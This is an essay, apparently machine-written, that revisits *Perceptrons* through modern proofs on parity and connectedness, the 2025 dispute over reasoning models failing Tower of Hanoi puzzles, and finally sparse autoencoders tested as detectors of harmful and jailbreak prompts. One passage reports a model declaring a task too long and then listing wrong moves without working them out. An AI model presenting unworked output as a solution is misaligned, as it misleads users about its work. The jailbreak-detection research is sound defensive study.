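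Google DeepMind's results at the Mathematical Olympiad offer an unusually direct comparison between specialised and general systems. In 2024 it entered two specialised systems, one for geometry and one for formal proofs. People first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems solved four of the six, taking up to three days for some. In 2025 it entered a version of a general language model, which read the problems in English and solved five within the 4.5-hour limit. The more general system did better, but the comparison is not conclusive, because the problems were different and all the methods had improved in the meantime.

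In his talk *Perceptrons Revisited* (2015), the machine learning researcher Léon Bottou found something more forward-looking in the book. His outline has a heading on building on the work of others, with the comment that this anticipated foundation models, large networks that one group trains on broad data and others adapt to their own tasks. Such reuse gives a learner a lot of prior structure, which Minsky and Papert thought necessary, although the structure comes from earlier training.

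### Systems that reason in steps

In his foreword to a reissue of *Perceptrons*, Bottou (2017) wrote that he made progress only when he stopped asking whether the book had killed perceptron research. He asked instead what Minsky and Papert knew that researchers had missed in the 1960s and 1980s, and were probably still missing in recent work on deep learning.

The best candidate is the difference between computing an answer all at once and working it out in steps. Minsky and Papert chose to study machines with "no loops or feedback paths", and argued that a well-planned serial process can avoid a great deal of work by using earlier results to decide what to compute next. Many current AI systems have such loops. They write out intermediate steps and read them back before continuing, and some also run programs or look things up. One can therefore defend the 1988 predictions by saying that these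 systems succeed because they are no longer the uniform networks Minsky and Papert had in mind.

Good evidence supports part of this defence. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) tested the language model GPT-3 on addition problems that it had to answer directly. It got all the two-digit additions right, about 80 per cent of those with three digits, 25 per cent with four and 9 per cent with five. Minsky and Papert had described this kind of rapid deterioration on harder tasks in 1969. Addition is easy for a program that goes through the digits in order and carries, but GPT-3 could not write the carries down.

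Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) showed that a language model can solve more problems when it writes out its working. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they gave a model with 540 billion weights a set of school mathematics problems. It solved 18 per cent when the examples in its instructions contained only answers, and 57 per cent when the examples also showed the working and it wrote out its own. The weights were the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the written steps.

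But Wei and his colleagues found that the steps gave little or no benefit to models with fewer than about 100 billion weights, which often wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. Here small experiments failed to predict the results of large ones, as Minsky and Papert had warned, except that the large models did better than the small ones suggested.

The defence also doesn't support their predictions about training. The network that writes the steps still has to learn its weights by gradient descent on samples of data, so if they had been right, exponentially growing weights, local optima or noise would have stopped it from learning to write useful steps. The defence also doesn't apply to networks that succeeded without steps or tools, such as the one that read handwritten digits in 1989. It supports a narrower claim that, for tasks in which each step depends on the previous one, a single pass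 through a network is often a poor method, and a loop may be a more effective remedy than a larger network.

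## Do parity and connectedness still limit neural networks?

Parity and connectedness, the two main examples in *Perceptrons*, are good tests of that claim because researchers have since proved results about how modern networks handle both. People who say that neural networks "can't do" parity might mean that no setting of the weights computes it, that training doesn't find such a setting, or that the resources required grow too quickly with the number of inputs. The popular story of the book doesn't distinguish between these claims. A single-layer perceptron has no weights that compute parity if each of its features depends on too few inputs. A multilayer network can have weights that compute parity, but training may still fail to find them.

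### Why gradient descent struggles with parity

As with the Gamba perceptron, one layer of hidden units is enough to compute parity. But Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that ordinary training almost never finds the right weights when there are many points. Their proof covers gradient descent from random starting weights, with a little random noise at each step, which makes no meaningful progress unless the number of steps, or another quantity such as network size, grows exponentially with the number of points.

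The underlying reason is that parities over different sets of points are uncorrelated. Two points are enough to show this:

| Inputs | Parity of the first point | Parity of the second point | Parity of both points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Any two of the last three columns agree in exactly two of the four rows. Likewise, the parities of any two different sets of points agree on exactly half of all patterns. At least one point belongs to only one of the two sets. Switching that point on or off changes one parity but not the other, so every pattern on which the parities agree has a partner on which they disagree. A network that outputs the parity of 29 of the 30 relevant points is therefore right half the time, which is no better than chance.

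Gradient descent depends on partial success of this kind. It changes a weight according to how well the resulting change in the network's output would match the correct answers. With 30 points there are 2³⁰ parities, or about a billion. Since they are uncorrelated, the squares of the output change's correlations with all of them add up to at most a fixed total. The change can therefore match only a few parities well, and the average square is at most about a billionth of that total.

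Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, had turned this into a bound. Suppose the correct answer is the parity of a randomly chosen subset of *d* points. The part of the gradient that depends on the choice of subset then has an average squared size of at most *G*²/2ᵈ, where *G* measures how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. For 30 points, the typical size is at most *G*/32,768. Each training step would need about a billion examples to bring the sampling noise down to that size. The bound holds for every architecture, so they concluded that a deeper or wider network would not help.

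They also tested this on a network with one hidden layer that had ten units for each input, more than enough to represent any of the parities. As they added inputs, the network's accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell, and at around 30 inputs it did no better than guessing after a reasonable time.

The 2017 bound applies only when the learner does not know the subset in advance. It does not cover the parity of all the points, the version in *Perceptrons*, because then only one subset is possible. Shoshani and Shamir's proof covers that case. It shows that a trained network's score for a parity of *s* points is almost certainly below *e*^(−*s*/18), on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But the proof uses a simplified measure of error and, for ordinary settings, requires at least several hundred points, so it does not fully explain why training fails with far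 fewer.

The examples still contain enough information to identify the subset. Each example is an equation about which points belong to it. Suppose that, with three points, the answer is 1 for the pattern (1, 1, 0), 1 for (0, 1, 1) and 0 for (1, 1, 1). The first and third patterns differ only in the third point and have different answers, so the third point belongs to the subset. The second pattern then shows that the second point does not, and the first pattern shows that the first point does. A computer can solve such equations quickly, and the number of examples it needs grows only in proportion to the number of points.

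This method fails if some of the answers are wrong. According to *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), the best known algorithm for large parities with a constant rate of errors takes time close to exponential in the number of points. Large parities are hard to learn from clean data only for methods such as gradient descent, but noise seems to make them hard for every known method.

The claim that gradient descent cannot learn parity is too strong, even for clean data. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the 2017 work did not prove it, and shows that gradient descent on small batches can learn parities in a reasonable time if the network starts from carefully prepared weights. Shoshani and Shamir describe such networks as contrived, because the starting weights in effect contain a program for solving the equations. The limit applies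 to the networks and starting weights that people ordinarily use.

### Parity over a few points

Training is much more successful when only a few of the inputs matter. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks with 10, 20 or 30 inputs to compute the parity of two, three or four of them. They tried 15 network configurations, including one with a single neuron. For every combination of configuration and task, at least one step size led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least five of 25 runs.

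Most of the networks showed no improvement for a long time, and then their error fell suddenly. Barak and colleagues found good evidence that the networks were not finding the solution by random search, although the pattern looks like it. A random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, and none of the million runs did. The time to success also depended heavily on the starting weights and much less on which examples were used for training.

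They showed that the network makes steady progress before its error changes. If each input is written as +1 or −1, parity becomes multiplication. Suppose the correct answer is the product of the first two of five inputs, and a hidden unit starts with equal weights and turns on when most inputs are +1. The gradient for each weight depends on the correct answer times the input on that weight, averaged over the patterns that turn the unit on. For the first input, this product is *x*₁*x*₂ × *x*₁ = *x*₂, which averages 0.375. For the third input, it is *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, which averages −0.125. Training therefore changes the weights of the two relevant inputs three times as much as the other weights, and in the opposite direction. Over many steps, such small differences single out the relevant inputs.

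This signal fades quickly as the number of relevant inputs grows. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a conjecture that ordinary networks need on the order of *d*ᵏ⁻¹ steps to learn the parity of *k* out of *d* inputs. Researchers have proved this only under specific assumptions. With 30 inputs, it would mean about 900 steps if three inputs matter and about 5 × 10²⁰ if 15 do. Barak and colleagues tested no more than four relevant inputs in these trials, and even then the growth in steps became steeper as they added irrelevant inputs.

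### Can a transformer compute parity?

For every position in the input, each transformer layer takes a weighted average of the previous layer's outputs at other positions, then passes the result through a small network. The weights, called attention, depend on what the positions contain.

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved two limits on such networks. One applies to hard attention, in which each average includes only the highest-scoring position. Hahn showed that one can fix a small share of the inputs so that they capture all the attention. Even with 90 per cent of the inputs free to vary, the output then depends on only a limited number of them, however long the input is. Changing any of the other free inputs changes the parity but not the output. A perceptron with small features fails at parity for a similar reason, although in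 a hard-attention transformer, which positions affect the output depends on the input itself.

Real transformers use soft attention, which gives every position at least a little weight. Hahn proved a weaker limit for these transformers. Changing one symbol in an input of length *n* changes the final output by at most an amount proportional to 1/*n*. A transformer might still give the right answer for parity, but the probability it assigned to that answer would fall towards one half as the input grew.

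In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022), Chiang and Cholak then built a two-layer transformer that computes parity for inputs of any length. The first layer averages the inputs to get the fraction that are on, uses this to find the count *k*, and marks position *k*. The second layer checks whether the marked position is odd or even. The transformer was right on every test string of up to 1,000 symbols. Its confidence fell on longer inputs, as Hahn had predicted, but they fixed this with layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales the numbers inside the network. Hahn's proof had assumed that no component could magnify small differences without limit.

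So transformers can represent parity, but Chiang and Cholak failed when they tried to train one to compute it. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, offered an explanation based on sensitivity, the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs of a given length. The parity of *n* bits has sensitivity *n*, because flipping any bit changes the answer, while a majority vote has a sensitivity of only about √*n*. They proved that if a transformer computes a function as sensitive as parity, tiny random changes to its weights substantially change its answers on long inputs. The correct weights are therefore surrounded by much worse ones, which makes them hard for gradient descent to find.

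Recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and keep a running record, learn parity easily and still get it right on longer inputs. They only have to remember whether the count so far is odd, as in the short serial program for parity. Transformers are worse at parity but better at the language tasks people wanted them for, and researchers switched to them partly because they can process all the positions in parallel.

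### Written-out steps

A transformer can imitate a recurrent network by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives an example with eight inputs, four of which matter. The first two steps each compute the parity, or XOR, of two relevant inputs, and the last step computes the XOR of those two results.

This makes training much easier. With 30 inputs, 16 of which matter, there are about 145 million possible subsets of 16, and a nearly correct guess scores no better than a wildly wrong one. If the training examples include the intermediate results, the network has to learn 15 steps, each of which combines two values. In the conjecture about *d*ᵏ⁻¹ steps, *k* is then 2 for each parity it learns, instead of 16.

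Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had seen a similar effect in 2017 with pictures of sloping lines. Each example contained *k* pictures, and the network had to determine whether the number of lines sloping upwards was odd or even. When they trained the network only on the final answer, it learned the task for one or two pictures but failed completely for three, even after 20,000 steps. When they also trained it on which way each line sloped, it succeeded within 2,500 steps.

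More recent theoretical work supports these observations. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much more favourable guarantee for learning the parity of all the inputs with written steps than without them. Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki had proved in 2024 that transformers can efficiently learn the parity of an unknown subset of the inputs from examples that include the steps, but their model still had to write out the steps whenever it was used.

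*Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn to compute parity in one pass, without writing out intermediate steps. The network first learns from complete solutions. Training then deletes the steps, starting from the beginning, until the network has to give the answer immediately. The network could have represented the task all along, and needed the steps only to guide its training.

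Someone has to supply these steps, and for an unknown subset, the steps largely reveal which inputs belong to it. A designer who provides them solves part of the problem for the network, much as the designer of a perceptron did by choosing its features. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) tries to reduce this help. It trains a transformer in stages, on the parity of the first two inputs, then the first three and so on, and lets the network develop its own internal record of earlier results. In experiments, this worked much better than training on the same sequence of tasks without such a record. But someone still has to arrange the tasks in a helpful order, and the theoretical analysis assumes that the network has learned each parity perfectly before the next stage begins.

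Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues have proposed a more general explanation, which they call the "globality barrier". A task's globality is, roughly, how many parts of the input a learner has to examine together to do better than guessing. They argue that transformers cannot efficiently learn tasks of high globality without writing out intermediate steps. Globality resembles Minsky and Papert's order, which measures what a perceptron needs to get every answer right, but it concerns only what a learner needs to start doing better than guessing. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* notes that the general version of the argument is still a conjecture.

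### Connectedness as a problem about graphs

Researchers now usually study connectedness with graphs, which are nodes joined by links. The task is to decide whether a path of links leads from one node to another. To turn a figure on a grid into a graph, one treats each active square as a node and links squares that share an edge. Flat figures produce only some kinds of graph, so a proof that the task is hard for graphs in general does not necessarily apply to them.

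Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can determine which points are connected in any graph where no shortest path is longer than 3ᴸ links. Each layer can join up to three stretches of path found by the layers below, so the maximum length triples with each layer, from three links to nine and then 27. If the network's weights cannot be negative, it must fail on some graph with a shortest path of 3ᴸ + 1 links.

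They also trained standard two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 nodes. The transformers were almost perfect on new random graphs of the same kind. On graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes, they almost never got the whole graph right, although no path in these graphs is longer than nine links. Adding layers and trying many training settings did not help.

Their analysis of the simplified version points to a shortcut. In a random graph, two nodes that each have many links are probably connected, so a network can do well by counting links. In a pair of chains, almost every node has two links, so counting links doesn't show which chain a node belongs to.

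Ye and colleagues traced the shortcut to the training data. Some of the random graphs contained paths too long for the network to follow. It could still guess some of these connections by counting, so training strengthened the shortcut. When the researchers removed the graphs with long paths, both the simplified and the standard transformers learned the correct method. The networks were small, but the experiment shows that a problem with the data can easily look like a limit of the architecture.

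Whether a network can recognise connectedness also depends on which graphs it is given, just as a perceptron of order 4 can recognise it if none of the figures has a hole. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) considers grids whose links all have a fixed direction. A network can tell whether one node in such a grid can be reached from another by learning coordinates for each node and comparing them, without following any path. One coordinate per node is enough for a single chain, which is a one-dimensional grid, but not for a graph made up of several separate chains.

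Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer can decide connectivity for graphs of any size if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. The extra layers can repeat the same block, without new weights. They calculate that 32 layers are enough for graphs of 128 nodes and 80 layers for graphs of 2.1 billion, which is two more layers each time the number of nodes doubles. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that language models with 80 layers have learned them.

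Other ways of enlarging the network are less efficient. Merrill and Sabharwal's results imply that if the number of layers stays fixed, their width would have to grow faster than any fixed power of the input's length. Written steps also work, but their number has to grow faster than the logarithm of the input's length.

The limit on networks with a fixed number of layers rests on an unproved assumption. *Let Me Think!* (2025) explains that a transformer of this kind can do no more than a network of threshold units that also has a fixed number of layers and whose number of units grows as a fixed power of the input's size. Researchers commonly believe that these threshold networks cannot decide connectedness. The conjecture is well supported, but nobody has proved it, and Minsky and Papert had no theorem about connectedness for multilayer networks in 1969 either.

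### Is connectedness inherently serial?

Minsky and Papert believed that perceptrons fail at connectedness because the task is inherently serial. If the conjecture about threshold units is true, they were right that a fixed number of parallel steps is not enough. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) adds some evidence from large groups of computers that work in parallel and exchange messages in rounds. For graphs with few links, all known methods for testing connectedness this way seem to need a number of rounds that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of nodes.

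But the logarithm grows very slowly. On an image of 100 by 100 squares, a winding figure can contain a path of about 5,000 squares. The serial program in *Perceptrons* needs tens of thousands of steps for such an image, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal's rule gives about 45 layers for 10,000 nodes. The parallel method performs far more operations in total, since it examines many pairs of nodes at once, but it takes far fewer sequential steps. Connectedness therefore probably requires some serial computation, but much less than following the figure's boundary does.

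Serial steps help with parity for a different reason. A network with very few layers can compute parity, but it needs serial steps or some other help to learn how.

Neural networks succeeded despite these limits because most tasks people care about are not like parity. A network that has learned to recognise some letters, or to use the last few words of a sentence, makes fewer errors than one that has learned nothing, so gradient descent can build on partial progress. Real inputs also have a limited length, and Hahn pointed out that for any maximum length, some transformer can compute parity perfectly. He did not regard his theorems as conclusive evidence of practical limits, and suggested that the success of transformers shows how well a model can approximate human language even if it is too weak for the exact rules linguists usually assume. When a task requires an exact answer over a long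 input, a language model can write out the steps or run a short program.

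## When does a proved limit count against a whole approach?

Neural networks became the dominant approach to AI even though ordinary training still fails at large parities. A proof that some machine cannot do a task is therefore not enough to show that people should abandon the approach behind it. The argument against neural networks in 1969 needed more premises, which its supporters rarely spelled out:

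1. No single-layer perceptron with small features can tell whether a figure of any size is connected.
2. An approach that cannot do this is not worth pursuing.
3. Every other kind of neural network has the same limit, or nobody will find one without it at an acceptable cost.
4. Researchers should therefore drop neural networks.

The statement about single-layer perceptrons is a theorem, but the claim about what is worth pursuing was doubtful, because a machine can be useful without doing everything. Widrow's adaptive filters, for example, made fast modems possible even though they used a single weighted sum and could never have recognised connectedness.

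The claim about multilayer networks had the least support. Researchers already knew that the proved limit doesn't apply to a network with enough hidden units, so the argument depended on nobody finding a way to train one. The only evidence that nobody would was about ten years of failed attempts and Minsky and Papert's intuition that the extension to multiple layers was "sterile".

### What to ask about a negative result

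When someone offers a limit as a reason to give up an approach, a reader should check which assumptions the proof uses. The parity theorem, for example, does not apply when a designer connects each hidden unit to all the inputs.

It also matters whether the approach's defenders regard the tested version as typical. Block complained in 1970 that Minsky and Papert had mistaken a temporary design for the final one. In his 1988 retelling, Papert wrote that the book "was misleading in its suggestion" that one-layer networks were the heart of connectionism, though he may have been reporting the connectionists' complaint rather than conceding it.

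If a version without the limit already exists on paper, the critic has to explain what stops people from building it. Some obstacles are much more permanent than others:

| Obstacle | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| No suitable weights exist | Parity on a single-layer perceptron with small features | Only a different machine |
| Suitable weights exist, but nobody knows how to find them | Multilayer networks in 1969 | A new training method |
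| A method exists, but it costs too much | Very large networks in the 1980s | Cheaper computing, unless the cost grows exponentially with the task |

One can often describe the obstacle even more exactly. Gradient descent failed at hidden units in the 1960s because the output of a threshold unit jumps. The jump came from the designers' choice of unit, not from multilayer networks in general. Anyone who described the problem this way would have known to try a different unit. This is easier to see in hindsight, though. Few people thought of the jump as optional, perhaps because threshold units imitated nerve cells, which either fire or don't.

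### Limits that cover every learner

Some limits apply to a whole approach, or even to all approaches. Suppose a learner has to find out which of *d* inputs a parity depends on. There are 2ᵈ possible subsets, and the answer to each example is either 0 or 1. After *m* examples, there are at most 2ᵐ possible sequences of answers, so the learner can identify at most 2ᵐ of the subsets. With 30 inputs and 20 examples, any method will fail for at least 99.9 per cent of the subsets.

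This argument doesn't depend on how the learner works. It applies to neural networks, symbolic programs and people, even if they choose the examples themselves, so it gives no reason to prefer one approach to another. A limit counts against an approach only if it applies to every version of that approach that people could realistically use and at least one rival approach avoids it.

The 2017 bound on learning parities comes close to counting against a whole approach. It covers gradient descent on networks of every design but not programs that solve equations, so someone who has to identify large parities from clean data should use an equation-solving program. The bound does not count against using networks to read handwriting, where gradient descent can build on partial progress.

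### The case for leaving

Researchers who left neural networks in the 1960s only had to decide what to work on next. For that decision, they could count repeated failure as evidence against the approach and did not need a proof that it was hopeless.

Suppose a researcher in 1959 thought there was a 50 per cent chance that a practical training method existed, and that if one did, the field had a 10 per cent chance of finding it each year. The chance of success in the first year is 5 per cent. After ten years without success, the probability that a method exists has fallen to about 26 per cent, and the chance of finding it in the following year is 2.6 per cent.

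These numbers are invented, but they show how leaving could be sensible even though a method existed. A 2.6 per cent chance is a poor prospect for someone who has to renew a grant. But it may still be worthwhile for the field as a whole to have a few people work on something that unlikely, if success would be valuable enough. The individual decisions to leave are therefore easier to defend than the general belief that there was nothing left to find.

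Persisting would have had drawbacks too. If Widrow had spent the late 1960s on hidden units, he would have had less time for adaptive filters, which worked. The experiments that made backpropagation famous came in 1986, so a laboratory that had kept working on hidden units from 1965 might have spent 20 years with few results to show its sponsors. It might also have found the method much sooner, and nobody can tell which would have happened.

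### Which abandoned approaches people remember

Papert used the Wright brothers' first flight to discuss how to judge the first steps of an ambitious project. He found it hard to respect critics who complained that a short hop on a beach did not prove that useful air transport was feasible. But people remember the Wright brothers because aeroplanes turned out to work. Critics could have made the same complaint about many designs that came to nothing, and nobody would now fault them for it.

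The story of *Perceptrons* is famous partly because neural networks later succeeded. If researchers abandon 100 approaches after negative results and two of these later succeed, textbooks will tell the story of those two. A student who knows only those stories will conclude that critics are usually wrong, although they were right about the other 98. The history of neural networks shows that a limit proved for one machine can be wrongly extended to a whole approach, but it cannot show whether this happens two times in 100 or 50.

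Even in neural networks, researchers never returned to much of what they dropped in the 1960s. The networks that succeeded later had different units and a different training method, and did not use motor-driven potentiometers or Rosenblatt's random assignment of blame. Someone who said in 1969 that the existing machines had no future was largely right.

### The puzzles of 2025

In June 2025, a new dispute began about reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working before they answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), all at Apple at the time, tested reasoning models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic on four kinds of puzzle.

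One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg for temporary storage. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length. The models had to list every move, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

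Accuracy fell to zero on every puzzle once the puzzle was large enough. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but began to fail at around eight, which take 255. Near the point of failure, the models also wrote shorter reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. Including the correct procedure in the instructions did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

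They had measurements of particular models under particular conditions, not a proof like Minsky and Papert's, and they acknowledged that puzzles are "a narrow slice" of reasoning tasks. Others were less careful. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, called the paper "pretty devastating to LLMs" (large language models) in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM. He saw it as support for his argument, made since 1998, that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data but tend to break down outside it.

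The researcher Lawrence Chan compared the paper with *Perceptrons* in *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* (2025), where he put the book first in a list of claims from the past 60 years that neural networks have fundamental limitations. In such arguments, he wrote, the critic tends to admit that networks do impressive things, show that the networks fail in a simplified setting, and infer that the impressive results are an illusion.

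Chan's list is a biased sample of negative results, since every entry concerns an approach that succeeded. But he also wrote that a good criticism should rest on a strong empirical trend or an applicable theorem, address the reasons people are optimistic, and explain why the limit will persist when researchers try to overcome it, an explanation the 1969 argument lacked.

Taken too far, this requirement would protect any approach from criticism, because no one can prove that nobody will ever find a way around a problem. It would be fairer to expect critics to say exactly what the obstacle is, and defenders to name a version of the approach that avoids it and describe that version's drawbacks.

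### Impossible puzzles and long answers

Part of the evidence against the models was invalid. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there. The models scored zero on puzzles with six or more pairs, but Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that these have no solution when the boat holds three.

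According to a correction that Shin (2025) added to a blog post about the Apple paper, Lawsen wrote his comment as satire. Lawsen says the language model Claude Opus did most of the writing. Neither point affects the objection about River Crossing, which rests on an established result that anyone can check.

Lawsen also objected to the length of the answers. At about ten tokens (short pieces of text) per move, a solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and one for 13 disks about 82,000. Most of the models could write no more than 64,000. No solver can list the moves for 13 disks in this format within that limit, so failure there is no evidence about reasoning. But Lawsen conceded that most models had failed before nine disks, when a full solution would still have fit easily.

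He then asked several models for a program to print the solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy, though he ran too few trials for a reliable estimate. Chan reran part of the original experiment and found a simple reason why the amount of working shrank. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task would take too many tokens, gave the correct procedure, and then produced a wrong list of moves without working them out.

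In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles and all stacks of more than 12 disks. They replied that the models still failed too early for length to explain it. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255. Models also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested both sides' explanations on a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. When asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, which removed the problem of long answers, the model still began to fail at around eight disks. On River Crossing, it solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, and it had little trouble with boats for two, the size used for three pairs. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a boat for three, which leave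 very few legal ways to proceed. The failure at three pairs was therefore a weakness of particular models, and the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty.

### Were the models tested in a typical form?

Chan objected that chatbots already let their models run code, so there was little reason to judge a model without that ability. Shojaee and colleagues answered that they wanted to study reasoning itself. They wrote that a teacher who sets an integration exam already knows the answers and wants to find out whether the student understands the method.

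Their answer justifies testing what a model can do without tools. But such a test cannot support the broadest conclusion, that "current approaches" face a fundamental barrier, if the systems people actually use can get around that barrier by writing a short program. On this point, the puzzle results were a weaker argument against a whole approach than *Perceptrons* had been, because systems that could get around the limit were already in use in 2025, whereas in 1969 a trainable multilayer network that avoided the perceptron's limits was only a hope.

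### Why accuracy collapses

A sudden collapse may look as if the model has lost some ability, but small errors can produce it without any such change. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets *L* moves right with probability *p*ᴸ. Since each extra disk roughly doubles *L*, accuracy falls very quickly:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no error at 99% per move | Chance of no error at 99.9% per move |
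|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 1.7% |

Shojaee and colleagues had one model always choose the most probable next token, and it still collapsed. This rules out random choice as the main cause, but the most probable move can also be wrong, so the error rate could still be constant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten, which is better evidence against a constant error rate. Chan's observation may explain this difference, since a model that stops working out its moves will make more mistakes.

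The formula in the table assumes that nobody corrects an error. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system that can correct errors. It asks a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, for one move at a time, and each request contains the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move. The system discards answers that are too long or badly formatted, and keeps asking for the same move until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.

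In the worst case, all the wrong answers agree. The correct answer then gets *k* votes ahead first with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ). If *p* is 0.999 and *k* is 3, the chance of choosing a wrong move is about one in a billion. This works only if the model does not keep making the same mistake. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 steps and found no step that it got wrong both times.

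Their system solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. At 99.9 per cent accuracy per move and without voting, the chance of this would be less than one in 10⁴⁵⁵. The result shows that a language model can carry out a very long procedure if something checks each step, though not that the model could have planned the solution, since the designers had supplied the strategy and divided up the task. Compounding errors limit a single long, unchecked answer, and engineers can avoid that limit by making extra requests.

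### Newer models

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. Every model failed at some level, though Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro generally reached higher levels than the others. On the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded at the fourth level. Most models failed even the easiest Sudoku. But a badly formatted answer counted as a failure, so these scores do not measure reasoning alone.

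Utsho and colleagues proposed that accuracy would decline gradually if models reasoned and collapse abruptly if they only matched patterns. The table above shows that this test is unreliable for the Tower of Hanoi, because a solver with the same high accuracy on every move also sees its overall accuracy collapse as a few disks are added. Utsho and colleagues give the same formula but do not draw this conclusion from it.

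*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro did well at Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle like one of the original four. The amount of working grew in proportion to the plan's complexity, whereas the models of 2025 had written less as they approached failure. Performance was lower when the same kind of problem was presented as a graph, an unfamiliar form. This gives some support to Marcus's argument about training data, although some of the graph problems were still solved.

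By July 2026, part of the debate had moved from whether reasoning models fail to how they reach correct answers. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes research from the Santa Fe Institute in which such models did well on visual puzzles by using "surface-level" shortcuts. This criticism applies even when the answers are correct, so higher scores on the same puzzles cannot refute it. To test it, researchers would have to change the puzzles so that the shortcuts no longer work and see whether the models still solve them.

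## What does the case teach about judging alignment techniques?

The dispute over reasoning models was about what AI systems can do. Researchers have similar disputes about alignment techniques, methods meant to make an AI system pursue what its developers intend or to check whether it does. Someone shows that one version of a technique fails, and others have to decide whether to repair it, keep it for limited uses or give up the whole approach. *Perceptrons* rarely comes up in these arguments, but the comparison is still useful. With sparse autoencoders, debate and a theorem on jailbreaks, one can also ask which version failed and how much people concluded from the failure.

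### Sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text by computing long lists of numbers called activations. Each number usually responds to several unrelated things, so it is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to rewrite the activations in a more readable form. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, describe how an SAE turns a list of activations *x* into a list *z*, which can be much longer, and then approximately reconstructs *x* from *z*. In one common version, training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total size of the entries in *z*. The penalty pushes most entries to zero for any one piece of text.

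Researchers call the entries of *z* latents, and hope that each will correspond to one concept. Some seem to, such as one for Arabic text and another for the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers don't have to specify the concepts for the SAE in advance.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team reported a test of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The team tries to work out how a network computes its answers by examining its internal parts, and it had put much of its effort into SAEs. It reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals, such as detecting deception, they should already help with some practical task.

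The task was to tell from the activations of Gemma 2, a language model with nine billion weights, whether a user wanted something harmful. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, wordings designed to get around a model's refusals. The team trained its detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other collections, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

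The simplest detector was a linear probe, which works much like a single-layer perceptron and takes a weighted sum of the language model's activations. The SAE detectors also used a weighted sum, but of only a few latents. Smith and colleagues expected these to work better on new kinds of prompt, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

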